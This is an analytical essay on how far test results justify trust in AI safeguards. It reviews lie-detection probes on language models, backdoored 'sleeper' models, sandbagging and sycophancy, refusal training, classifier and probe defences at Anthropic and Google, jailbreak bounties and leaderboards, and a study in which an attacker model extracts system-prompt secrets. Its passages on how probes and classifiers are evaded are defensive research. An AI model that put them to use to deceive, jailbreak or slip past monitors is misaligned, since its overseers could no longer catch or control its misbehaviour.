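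The new probe scored 0.980 with separate prompts, 0.976 with a shared prompt and 1.000 in all three confounder tests. The perfect scores were expected, because the team had built the training data to pass such tests. The shared-prompt score is much better evidence, since the training data contained no astrologers or medieval physicians. The added questions caused the higher scores, because a probe trained on otherwise similar data without them scored only 0.885 with a shared prompt and 0.105 for compliance.

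The team expects that more confounders remain, and their results support this. With Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe of Cooney and colleagues scored at least 0.99 in all three confounder tests but 0.171 with a shared prompt. Something else must have caused the low score, and nobody has identified it. The repaired probe also did worst on fictional characters. With Gemma 3 27B, it scored only 0.693 on the wizard with a shared prompt, perhaps because the model was trained on so much text about that world that its facts are entangled with real ones.

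The low scores with a shared prompt may have another cause. A flat-earther who says that the Earth is round has arguably lied, so a probe based on "Did you lie?" might be correctly detecting that the character is lying, rather than whether the statement is false. The test with Nora's private belief counts against this, because the same probe's output matched the truth rather than her belief on both Llama and Gemma 4. But that test may not settle the matter, because Nora's belief is only a sentence in a prompt, whereas the model has to play the flat-earther itself.

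### How much comes from the text?

Other studies in 2026 found similar problems with different methods. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes on input stripped of the passages that reveal a behaviour, such as an instruction to underperform or written reasoning that mentions the behaviour. The AUROC fell by 8 to 38 percentage points across tests of sandbagging, bias and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

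Removing a passage from the probe's input does not remove its influence, because the activations at later tokens depend on everything the model has already read. Some of the remaining score may therefore still come from the removed text. To avoid this, the study also trained models to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. For sandbagging, the probe's AUROC was then 0.51, about chance, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test. For bias, it was 0.58, compared with 0.74.

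Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes in the manner of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. They then calculated how much of the variance in the probes' performance went along with each choice:

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 70.6% | 71.0% |
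| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend partly on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They wrote 57 pairs of instructions but compared only three layers on Gemma, and the share for layers might have been larger if they had included very early ones. Even so, the instructions clearly matter a great deal.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive and that different kinds of deception need different probes. With the usual instructions, the AUROC was 0.984 on one collection of lies and 0.374 on another, in which a model is under pressure to deny something it knows. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the second score to 0.697, but the researchers chose them by looking at the test results. In a fairer check, they made test data for 16 kinds of deception. The probe meant for each kind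 was among the three best in 8 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

The figures also fit a less favourable explanation, that the probe mainly recognises instructions resembling those in its training. The choice of instructions would then matter most. One of the team's examples suggests this. A model had to speak for Boeing and protect the company's reputation, and the usual probe flagged its answer as deceptive although the answer was true. As in the test with the brackets, telling the truth went against the instructions.

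### Can more varied training repair a probe?

Kumar asked models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and Shakespeare. A probe trained on plain answers had an AUROC of 0.993 on the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, but averaged 0.485 when the model answered in these styles. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probe on the other four, where it averaged 0.983. Kumar concludes that the failure came entirely from narrow training data.

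This is too strong, because the second experiment also used a different layer of the network. At that layer, the probe trained only on plain answers already averaged 0.921 on the same four styles. Training on several styles raised the average to 0.983, but most of the recovery from the first probe's collapse apparently came from the change of layer.

Kumar also found that in 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model had been told to lie but gave the correct answer. The probe separated these cases from honest ones just as well as it did the actual lies, which makes the recovered score harder to interpret. The probe seems to detect that the model has been instructed to deceive. Such a monitor could be useful, but it cannot show whether a particular answer is false.

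### Comparison with models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues used prompts to make 31 models lie. The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84 on these models, and it tended to work better on the more capable ones. The prompts, 64 encouraging honesty and 64 encouraging lying, were far more varied than in most tests, but each lie still came with a prompt to lie and each true answer with a prompt to be honest. The first test with the 15 characters had the same confounder, so these good scores do not contradict the later failures.

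Their experiments with secrets avoid this problem. In one, a single system prompt instructed a model to hide that it knew the user's gender, and this prompt preceded both its lies about gender and its honest answers to other questions. The probe's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.91 in the ordinary test. On the models trained to keep secrets, its AUROC was 0.75 and its balanced accuracy was 0.52. Two teams with quite different data therefore found that this probe performs much worse when the prompt no longer indicates whether the model will lie.

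The "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.90 on the prompted gender secret but 0.328 on the characters with a shared prompt. In the gender test, the model produced its own answers, while in the character test the researchers inserted a true answer that the character was unlikely to give. The probe might therefore work well on a model's own lies but fail on inserted text.

*Rift* (2026), by contrast, reports that a deception probe built on one family of models also works on others, and across languages and ways of prompting a lie. If this holds up, the probe's signal is not a quirk of one network. But the models could share a confounder. For instance, they all learn to follow instructions and may represent obedience in similar ways. *Rift* argues that prompt length does not explain its cross-language signal, which would rule out one confounder but not others.

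### A flawed method or narrow data?

The failures could mean that linear probes are too simple to detect lies, or that researchers have trained them on the wrong examples. The repaired probe is the best evidence for the second explanation. It is a linear classifier like most of the others, and changing its training data was enough to make it respond to truth in cases where the others had responded to something else.

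Yoo and Skapars reached a similar conclusion with a smaller Llama model. A probe trained on role-playing scenes had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging. They then described the activations by 100 directions and used some sandbagging examples to choose about 14 of them. A probe trained on the same scenes but using only those directions reached about 0.83. Its weights still came only from the scenes, so the scenes had contained a useful signal that the first probe had mixed with less useful ones. An operator facing an unknown kind of deception would not have examples to choose directions this way. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions instead, the AUROC rose only to 0.662.

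Other evidence for a usable signal is weaker than it looks. Moustafa and colleagues found that probes trained on standard data averaged between 0.41 and 0.48 on four collections of lies, while probes trained on part of each collection averaged 0.93 on the rest. The second group may have learned a clear sign of lying in the activations that probes don't learn from the standard data, but they could have scored just as high by learning each collection's own confounders.

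More variety alone is not a reliable remedy either. When Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied instructions of Natarajan and colleagues, the median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81, though some models improved. The repaired probe was trained on a much narrower set of facts, but its designers had chosen the examples to break particular links. This suggests that the number of kinds of example in the training data matters less than whether any shortcut still predicts the label in all of them.

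On the present evidence, the narrow data are the main cause of such mistakes, but the method also makes them easy to make. A linear probe uses whatever separates the training examples, and people can only remove the confounders they think of. Passing every reversed test rules out only the explanations that somebody named, but it is far better evidence than another high score on the original kind of data. Von Klinski and colleagues have not yet tried their probe on models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues have released 13 such models, so this could be the next test.

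## What evidence stands behind the safeguards of today's language models?

Google now uses linear probes, once only a research tool, to help protect its Gemini models from misuse, and Anthropic has tried one on a month of real traffic. Both companies combine probes with two older safeguards, refusal training and separate classifiers.

Published defences of this kind have a poor record. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve of them, most with attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Some safeguards that companies have built for their own products have withstood far more attack, but mostly in tests the companies ran themselves.

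### Training a model to refuse

Developers build the first safeguard into the model itself by rewarding it during training for refusing harmful requests. Like the objective of adversarial training, this reward specifies the behaviour developers want, but not what the network learns in order to produce it.

Language models rarely give dangerous help to people who ask for it plainly. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) put requests about chemical weapons and explosives to models from four developers, and almost none of the requests got a useful answer. Separate filters may have stopped some of them, so the result can't be attributed to refusal training alone.

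Refusal training does much worse against *jailbreaks*, which get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a Claude model without other safeguards refused only 14% of jailbreak attempts. The model may have learned to refuse harmful requests mainly in familiar forms, but these figures cannot show what in a request makes it refuse.

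### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, added two classifiers, one for what the user writes and one for what the model answers. Each is a language model trained for this task. They made them as follows:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
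2. A language model without refusal training wrote questions and answers of both kinds.
3. Other programs translated and paraphrased these texts or disguised them as known jailbreaks.
4. The researchers trained the classifiers on the results, together with many harmless texts to limit false alarms.

After each token, the output classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there.

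To test a prototype, the researchers invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000. The attackers were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on most of the harmful requests in a field, and had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Together they spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

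But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for ordinary use. A later version, designed to block requests about chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power. It blocked over 95% of the jailbreak attempts in an automated test. The thousands of hours of attack were against the prototype, not this later version with the low refusal rate.

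Further testing was less favourable. In a 2026 account of the project, Anthropic says that someone in its bounty programme for the first generation found a universal jailbreak. The company's researchers also tested a newer implementation of the same design, and attackers found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours each.

### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the system that Anthropic developed next. Their first change was an *exchange classifier*, which judges an answer together with the question, because some harmful answers look innocent alone. This raised the computing cost by half. They then reduced the cost by using a cheap detector to decide which conversations needed the expensive one. The final system works in three steps:

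1. A linear probe reads the chatbot's activations, from all layers, while the chatbot is writing its answer.
2. If the probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier examines the exchange.
3. The system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's and blocks the answer if the total is too high.

The probe adds almost no computation because the chatbot has to compute the activations anyway. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token.

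Paid testers attacked each version of the safeguards. A *high-risk vulnerability* was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. A *universal jailbreak* had to get answers to all eight.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
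| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours trying to break the final system. Anthropic estimates that the system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the chatbot, and this saving is the clearest result.

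The improvement in security is less certain because there were so few successful attacks. If the final system and the previous generation were equally easy to break, we would expect about three of the 14 vulnerabilities found across both to be in the final system, and we would see one or none there about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the bounties during the project.

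The zeros in the table depend on who was attacking. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in the system with two separate classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Anthropic also reports an 87% fall in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% in the 2025 study to 0.05%. The fall is about a third if measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for the previous generation. The 0.05% covers everything the system flagged in a month of traffic, so some of those requests may have been harmful.

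### Why does the probe help?

Anthropic's explanation is that the activations reflect something like a suspicion of harm and are harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output. This is a stated reason in the sense used earlier, and it is plausible.

Cunningham and colleagues found that, on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe and the separate classifier agreed less closely in their scores than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone, so the combination seems to work because its parts make different mistakes. The test does not show what the probe responds to, and it used a fixed set of exchanges. As with the lie detectors, a probe can score very well on such data by responding to a confounder.

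### Google DeepMind's probes and long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give a more detailed account of how probes fail. They wanted to detect requests for help with computer attacks before Gemini answered. People who defend computers send very similar requests, so the researchers included harmless security questions in the tests. The probe they selected flagged 6.7% of the short harmless questions and missed 8.6% of the short attack requests. It can't be detecting only the topic of computer security, or it would have flagged nearly all of the harmless questions.

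They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. Early designs missed nearly every attack inside a long prompt:

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed | Attacks rewritten to avoid detection missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
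| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The first failure comes from averaging over long prompts. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, its tokens get only 1/9,000 of the weight in the average score. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens can still outweigh the few harmful ones.

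One remedy is to use the highest score anywhere in the prompt, but longer prompts are then more likely to raise a false alarm. If each short passage has a one-in-a-million chance of looking harmful by accident, a prompt with 10,000 passages would raise a false alarm about 1% of the time, and one with 900,000 would do so about 59% of the time.

The selected probe, a compromise, computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

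The researchers had evidence for their explanation of this failure, because changing how the probe combined its scores largely removed it. That change did not solve the problems caused by other changes in the input. The selected probe still missed more than two fifths of the rewritten attacks and about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

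Overall, the selected probe was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers' weighted error was 2.64% for the probe and 2.04% for Flash, with wide margins of uncertainty. Consulting Flash on the 8% of prompts where the probe's confidence was lowest gave a lower error than either alone, though the margins overlapped here too. These findings informed the probes that Google deployed.

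### Measuring a safeguard by the cost of defeating it

Companies test their safeguards on different questions with different attackers, so their results are hard to compare. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tried the same attacks on leading models from four developers. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and generated 1,000 random combinations of them. An experienced attacker chose another 500 combinations. The researchers called a combination universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72 harmful requests in one of five fields, such as biology or computer attacks.

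The dollar figures for the two models that held come from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026):

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
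| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Nobody has to know how a safeguard works to measure this cost. If a share p of the combinations succeeds and testing one costs c dollars, an attacker who picks them at random needs 1/p tries on average and spends

c/p.

Both numbers come from running attacks and counting, so the method works even on systems whose design is secret. Even when every attack fails, it gives a lower limit on how many tries an attacker should expect to need. If 0.3% of combinations worked, 1,000 tries would all fail only about 5% of the time. So after 1,000 failures, the true share is probably lower, and the attacker should expect to need more than about 330 tries. Timm and colleagues use a more elaborate formula that also corrects for combinations that largely duplicate each other.

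A low attack cost is strong evidence against a safeguard, but a high cost is much weaker evidence in its favour. Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks, which don't adjust to the model's responses. The $14,000 cost applies only to random search with FAR.AI's tools, and an attacker with a better method might pay far less. Anthropic's researchers may also have already prepared for some of the techniques, since they thank FAR.AI for attacking earlier versions of their classifiers.

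The scoring probably also missed some jailbreaks. The automatic graders missed 23.6% of the successful answers that people had identified. If that rate held throughout, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score only about 73% and not count as universal. Timm and colleagues argue that this does not affect the comparison between models, which seems right given the size of the gap. They did not check whether the dangerous answers were correct.

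How hard a safeguard is to break also doesn't show which of its layers stopped the attacks, or whether that layer will stop them in the next model. Among the expert's combinations, 10 were universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on its replacement, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the number stayed about the same or rose, so someone who had tested only biology would have concluded that the safeguards had improved overall.

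The UK's AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its testers take to break them. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the testers broke every system they tried, but that the time they needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies credits the gains to engineering effort, which fits FAR.AI's finding that the resistance of models from the same period can differ more than a hundredfold.

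### A safeguard that anyone can understand

All these safeguards depend on what a network has learned. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared several such defences with an ordinary program. One model had three secrets, such as an access code, in its system prompt, and a second model tried to extract them. The second model saw the responses and adapted its next attempts, for up to 500 rounds of ten attacks.

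Each single defence that relied on a model failed within 300 rounds. The exception was an output filter, which blocks any answer containing pieces of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, though the six runs they describe add up to 30,000. The filter's success is easy to explain because it compares strings of characters, and no argument in a prompt can change that.

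The score of zero mainly shows that the filter blocks exact copies. The researchers detected leaks by searching the answers for the secrets or for long phrases from the prompt, which is nearly the same check that the filter performs. An answer that conveyed a secret in a different form could therefore pass the filter and go uncounted.

The model-based defences also worked better together than the headline suggests. With all of them in place and the filter removed, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak, but none scored above 0.10. Leaking a single secret would have scored 0.30, so these attacks revealed only the chatbot's name or phrases from its instructions. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such systems, and the paper recommends those tools.

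Still, such checks work wherever a program can recognise exactly what must not happen, as with the file deletions mentioned earlier, but not for dangerous advice about biology, because nobody can list every sentence that would count. An even simpler safeguard for secrets, which Deep and colleagues also recommend, is to leave them out of the prompt wherever possible.

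## How much confidence does an unexplained record of success justify?

Test results are almost the only evidence that most safeguards on today's language models work. The value of those results depends on how often a flawed safeguard would produce the same results, as a calculation with invented figures can show.

### What each test adds

Suppose researchers propose 1,000 defences and 10% are sound, meaning that no attack within their threat model defeats them. Sound defences pass every test. A flawed defence passes its designers' own tests 80% of the time and survives an outside expert's attack 10% of the time. A second expert, using entirely different methods, also fails to break 10% of the flawed defences.

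| Stage | Sound defences left | Flawed defences left | Chance that a remaining defence is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After the designers' tests | 100 | 720 | 12% |
| After the first expert's attack | 100 | 72 | 58% |
| After the second expert's attack | 100 | about 7 | 93% |

Passing the designers' tests means very little, because most flawed defences pass them as well. In general,

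new odds = old odds × (share of sound defences that pass) / (share of flawed defences that pass).

The designers' tests multiply the odds by 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each expert's attack multiplies them by 10.

If the second expert only repeats the first one's attack, the same 72 flawed defences survive it and the probability stays at 58%. Most real attacks overlap to some extent. If the second attack misses 60% of those 72 defences, 43 flawed ones remain and the probability rises to 70%.

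The answer also depends on what share of proposed defences are sound. If only 1% were, the probability that a defence is sound after surviving both attacks would be 56% instead of 93%. Nobody knows the true share, and dividing defences into sound and flawed is a simplification, since adversarial training stops many attacks but lets others through. How often an attack misses flaws is easier to measure, because testers can plant errors for it to find, as Zimmermann and colleagues did.

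Often a reader knows only that nobody has published a successful attack on a defence. Suppose experts attack a random one in five of the defences that passed their designers' tests, and publish every success. A flawed defence then has an 82% chance of having no published break, so the lack of one raises the probability of soundness only from 12% to 14%. Knowing that experts had tried and failed to break the defence would be much more useful, but failed attacks are hard to publish.

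### No misses in 300 trials

A perfect score in a test does not mean that a detector never misses. If it misses a share p of attacks, the chance that it catches all of n randomly chosen ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A detector that misses 1% of attacks has about a 4.9% chance of catching 300 in a row. A detector that catches all 300 therefore probably misses less than about 1% of such attacks. Statisticians attach 95% confidence to this limit because a detector with a higher miss rate would do so well less than 5% of the time. After n attacks without a miss, the limit is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. To bring it down to 0.1%, the testers would need 3,000 attacks without a miss.

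The rule assumes that the testers drew the attacks independently from the same mixture that the detector will receive in use. If the 300 attacks are 30 paraphrases of each of ten originals, and the detector treats all paraphrases of an original alike, the testers have run only ten independent trials, and the limit is about 26%.

A change in the mix of attacks can do more damage. Suppose the detector catches every attack of a common kind and misses every attack of a rare kind, which makes up 0.5% of the total. It would have a 22% chance of a perfect score on 300 random attacks, because that is the chance that none of them are the rare kind. Its true miss rate would be 0.5%, well within the limit. If the rare kind later grows to half of all attacks, the miss rate rises to 50%. An opponent who discovers the rare kind will use only that kind, which raises the miss rate to 100%.

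The rule in this example was correct, since it only described the mixture in the test. To expect the same result elsewhere, one needs a reason to think the difference won't matter.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew how

Doctors have argued for much longer than engineers about whether a good reason to trust something has to include knowing how it works. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) lists treatments that doctors accepted because of comparative studies, in which some patients get the treatment and others do not. People took aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain. Researchers still do not understand well how general anaesthesia works, or how electrical stimulation deep in the brain suppresses the tremors of Parkinson's disease.

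Waiting for an explanation can do harm. In the 1840s, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer women died after giving birth when doctors disinfected their hands. His colleagues rejected the finding, arguably because they did not yet know about germs and could not see why disinfection would help. Howick points out that many mothers and babies would have lived if hospitals had acted on the results without waiting for an explanation.

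*Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) similarly argues that a medical AI program's reliability gives people a reason to trust its results, and that more transparency is not always necessary. Suppose a program that doctors can understand finds 90 of every 100 tumours and an opaque one finds 95, with equally few false alarms. A hospital that insists on the first program would miss five more tumours in every hundred.

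The argument holds only if the hospital uses the program for the same decision it was tested on. Caruana and colleagues reported on a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated those with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was correct in its data, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, which kept many of them alive. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger, because it would have withheld the care that made the ratings accurate.

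### Can a process be trustworthy if nobody can follow it?

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, ask when it is reasonable to believe results that no human can check. They discuss computer simulations, such as models of an epidemic, which are *epistemically opaque* because nobody can check every step of the calculation. Their answer adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but we can't conclude this if an unreliable machine made today's cup by luck.

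Goldman did not require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require reasons for thinking so, and their *computational reliabilism* lists four sources for them:

- Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- In robustness analysis, researchers build several different models and see whether they all produce the same result.
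- The techniques in the program may have a history of success or failure elsewhere.
- Experts can judge whether the assumptions and the results are plausible.

Durán and Formanek think that much of this applies to other uses of computers if suitable methods exist. But each source is weaker for deep-learning defences than for simulations. Verification compares a program with a specification, and nobody can write down the rule that a lie detector should compute. Validation is possible, but it consists of the same tests whose value is in question.

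Robustness analysis works only if the models do not share a mistake. Durán and Formanek give the example of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. The simulations had quite different structures but agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though in one of them 5% to 10% more of the population fell ill. This is good evidence that the timing does not come from a quirk of either model, but both could still rest on the same false assumption. The lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested on Llama did share a mistake. Eight of the nine probes, though trained on different data, ranked disobedient truths as more deceptive than obedient lies, so their agreement would have been a poor reason to trust any of them.

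The history of similar defences mostly counts against a new one. Durán and Formanek accept that failures are part of the record, so on their account a new image defence that had passed only its designers' tests would deserve little trust. They consider expert judgement a weak source of support on its own, and reviewers at leading conferences approved many of the defences that later failed.

The espresso machine is also an imperfect comparison, because Goldman's argument is about reusing a reliable process in similar circumstances. Nobody chooses the beans to spoil the coffee, but attackers look for circumstances in which a defence has not yet been tested. Durán and Formanek have a good answer to the objection that we can never trust what we cannot follow, but their account does not show how far to trust a record of success when someone is trying to defeat the defence.

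### Do causal claims need a mechanism?

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that a causal claim in medicine needs evidence both that the outcome differs depending on whether the supposed cause is present and that some mechanism connects the two. They require a mechanism because things often go together by accident or because of a common cause. For example, regions with more storks may have higher birth rates, but there is no known way for storks to increase births.

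A study of prayer seems to support the view that a result deserves less confidence when no known mechanism could explain it. In 2000, the physician Leonard Leibovici took the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996, divided them at random into two groups, and had someone pray for one group. The patients in that group had had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays. Few people would conclude that prayer can shorten a fever that ended years earlier, and the obvious reason is that no known mechanism works backwards in time.

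Howick replies that one can reject the result without mentioning mechanisms. The death rates were similar, the typical hospital stay differed by only a day, and it is unclear whether Leibovici had chosen in advance which outcomes to count. Someone who compares 20 unrelated outcomes has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference by luck. The same can happen when researchers try a detector on many layers of a network and report the best result.

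He also gives an example in which both kinds of evidence misled doctors. In the 1980s, researchers compared the records of 2,656 women who took hormones after the menopause with those of 3,437 who did not. The women who took them seemed less likely to die of almost everything except cancer. The mechanism was plausible too, since oestrogen was thought to lower fats in the blood, widen the blood vessels and prevent clots. Doctors prescribed the hormones widely. Then a large randomised trial in 2002 found that the hormones seemed to increase heart disease and strokes. Some researchers think the hormones may still protect women in their fifties, but others doubt it.

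In the earlier studies, women who did not take the hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Hormone tablets do not protect against murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways, perhaps in wealth or where they lived. If a treatment appears to have an effect it cannot have, something else is probably producing at least part of the result. The confounder tests for lie detectors rely on the same reasoning.

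Williamson told Howick that Howick had misunderstood the thesis. It requires evidence that *some* mechanism links cause and effect, which a randomised trial can provide even if nobody knows what the mechanism is. Howick finds this circular, because the trial would count as evidence of a mechanism only by showing the effect. For detectors, though, the weaker requirement makes some sense. MacDiarmid and colleagues found no signal in a model without the backdoor. This ruled out some artefacts of the test and gave them evidence that their probe responded to something the backdoor training had produced, although they could not say exactly what.

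### How plausible mechanisms have done harm

Drugs for irregular heartbeats are a worse case than the hormones. Certain irregular beats after a heart attack often precede sudden death, so doctors expected drugs that suppress them to save lives. Controlled trials later showed that some of the drugs killed patients. According to one estimate Howick cites, they killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War.

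The drugs affected the heartbeat as the explanation predicted, and doctors accepted this instead of measuring deaths. Papernot and colleagues made a similar mistake when they took the smaller slopes as a sign that defensive distillation worked. Both groups checked one step in their explanation and assumed the rest was true.

Howick would still accept an argument from a mechanism if researchers have identified every link between the treatment and the outcome, know how each link responds to intervention, and have allowed for side effects and chance. One of his examples is radiotherapy for a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that presses on the windpipe. Studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe. Since removing an obstruction makes breathing easier, Howick thinks doctors could have recommended the treatment for breathing problems without another trial.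 When researchers ran one anyway, they found that it did help patients breathe.

A few defences meet this standard, such as a filter that blocks exact copies of a secret, or randomised smoothing within the certified distance. Most explanations of how a defence works inside a neural network are more like the argument for the heart drugs, with one or two measured links and several that seem plausible.

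### From rats to people, and from planted backdoors to real ones

Mechanisms may be more useful for deciding whether a result will carry over to a new population, which is a problem even for well-run trials. In a European trial of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, the risk of bleeding inside the skull was minimal. *Can understanding mechanisms solve the problem of extrapolating* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) uses this finding as an example of an average result that does not apply to everyone who later takes the drug.

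In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel describes a problem he calls the *extrapolator's circle*. Researchers test a chemical on rats because they cannot ethically test it on people. But to know that rats are a good guide to how the chemical affects people, they would seem to need to know its effects on people already, which would make the rat test unnecessary.

Steel's way out is *comparative process tracing*, which compares only those stages of the process where the two populations are most likely to differ. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, retells his main example, which concerns aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. They cause cancer in rats but had not been found to do so in mice. Researchers wanted to know which animal was the better guide to humans:

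1. They compared the first stage of metabolism, which was similar in all three species.
2. They compared the second stage. Mice made the poison harmless very effectively at this point, but rats and humans did not.
3. They looked at what the poison did to DNA. It caused the same kind of mutation in living rats and in human cells in a dish.

The rat was therefore the better guide to humans, and the researchers had found this out without giving anyone the poison. They already knew that people exposed to aflatoxins got cancer more often, but that alone could not show what caused the cancer.

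Trott thinks that the circle also matters for research on language models. The two-text probe is a good example. The sleeper agents correspond to the rats, and a model that has become deceptive in some other way to the humans. To confirm that the probe works on such a model, researchers would need examples of its deception, and if they could already recognise those reliably, they might not need the probe.

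The researchers suspected that planting the backdoor had made the probe's signal so strong. Process tracing therefore suggests looking instead at how a model acquires its bad behaviour, since that is the stage most likely to differ. Researchers could train models to deceive by several routes, without a planted trigger, and measure whether a similar signal appears. These models would still be stand-ins, but if the signal appeared in only one of them, that would be a strong reason not to rely on the probe elsewhere.

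Steel's critics doubt that we can rely so heavily on mechanisms. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, is largely sympathetic, but notes that several mechanisms can produce the same statistics, so a matching result does not show that the mechanism is the same. She also points out that doctors usually apply the results of randomised trials to other patients without comparing mechanisms. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, add that our knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete, that it may not apply outside the laboratory, and that a mechanism can behave paradoxically. Howick's earlier paper mentions a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat.

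Steel also points out that an intervention can change the system it was designed for, which matters a great deal for defences. His example is an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first everyone benefited, including the poor villagers who worked in the fields. But the landowners now had to harvest quickly before planting again, so they began renting machines, and the labourers earned less. A correct account of the village before the project would not have been a good guide to the village afterwards.

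Installing a detector can have the same effect, because it gives attackers a reason to avoid whatever it detects. An operator who knows why the detector works also knows what an attacker would have to change to evade it, which can't be learned from a score.

### Ciphers without a proof

Cryptographers also face opponents, yet they trust some ciphers that nobody has proved secure, including the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's internet traffic. NIST invited proposals for the standard in 1997, and cryptographers spent the next few years attacking the fifteen candidates in public before NIST chose one in 2000. In 2011 researchers found an attack on the full cipher that is about four times faster than trying every key. With the shortest keys, the attack still takes about 2¹²⁶ steps, far more than anyone can carry out.

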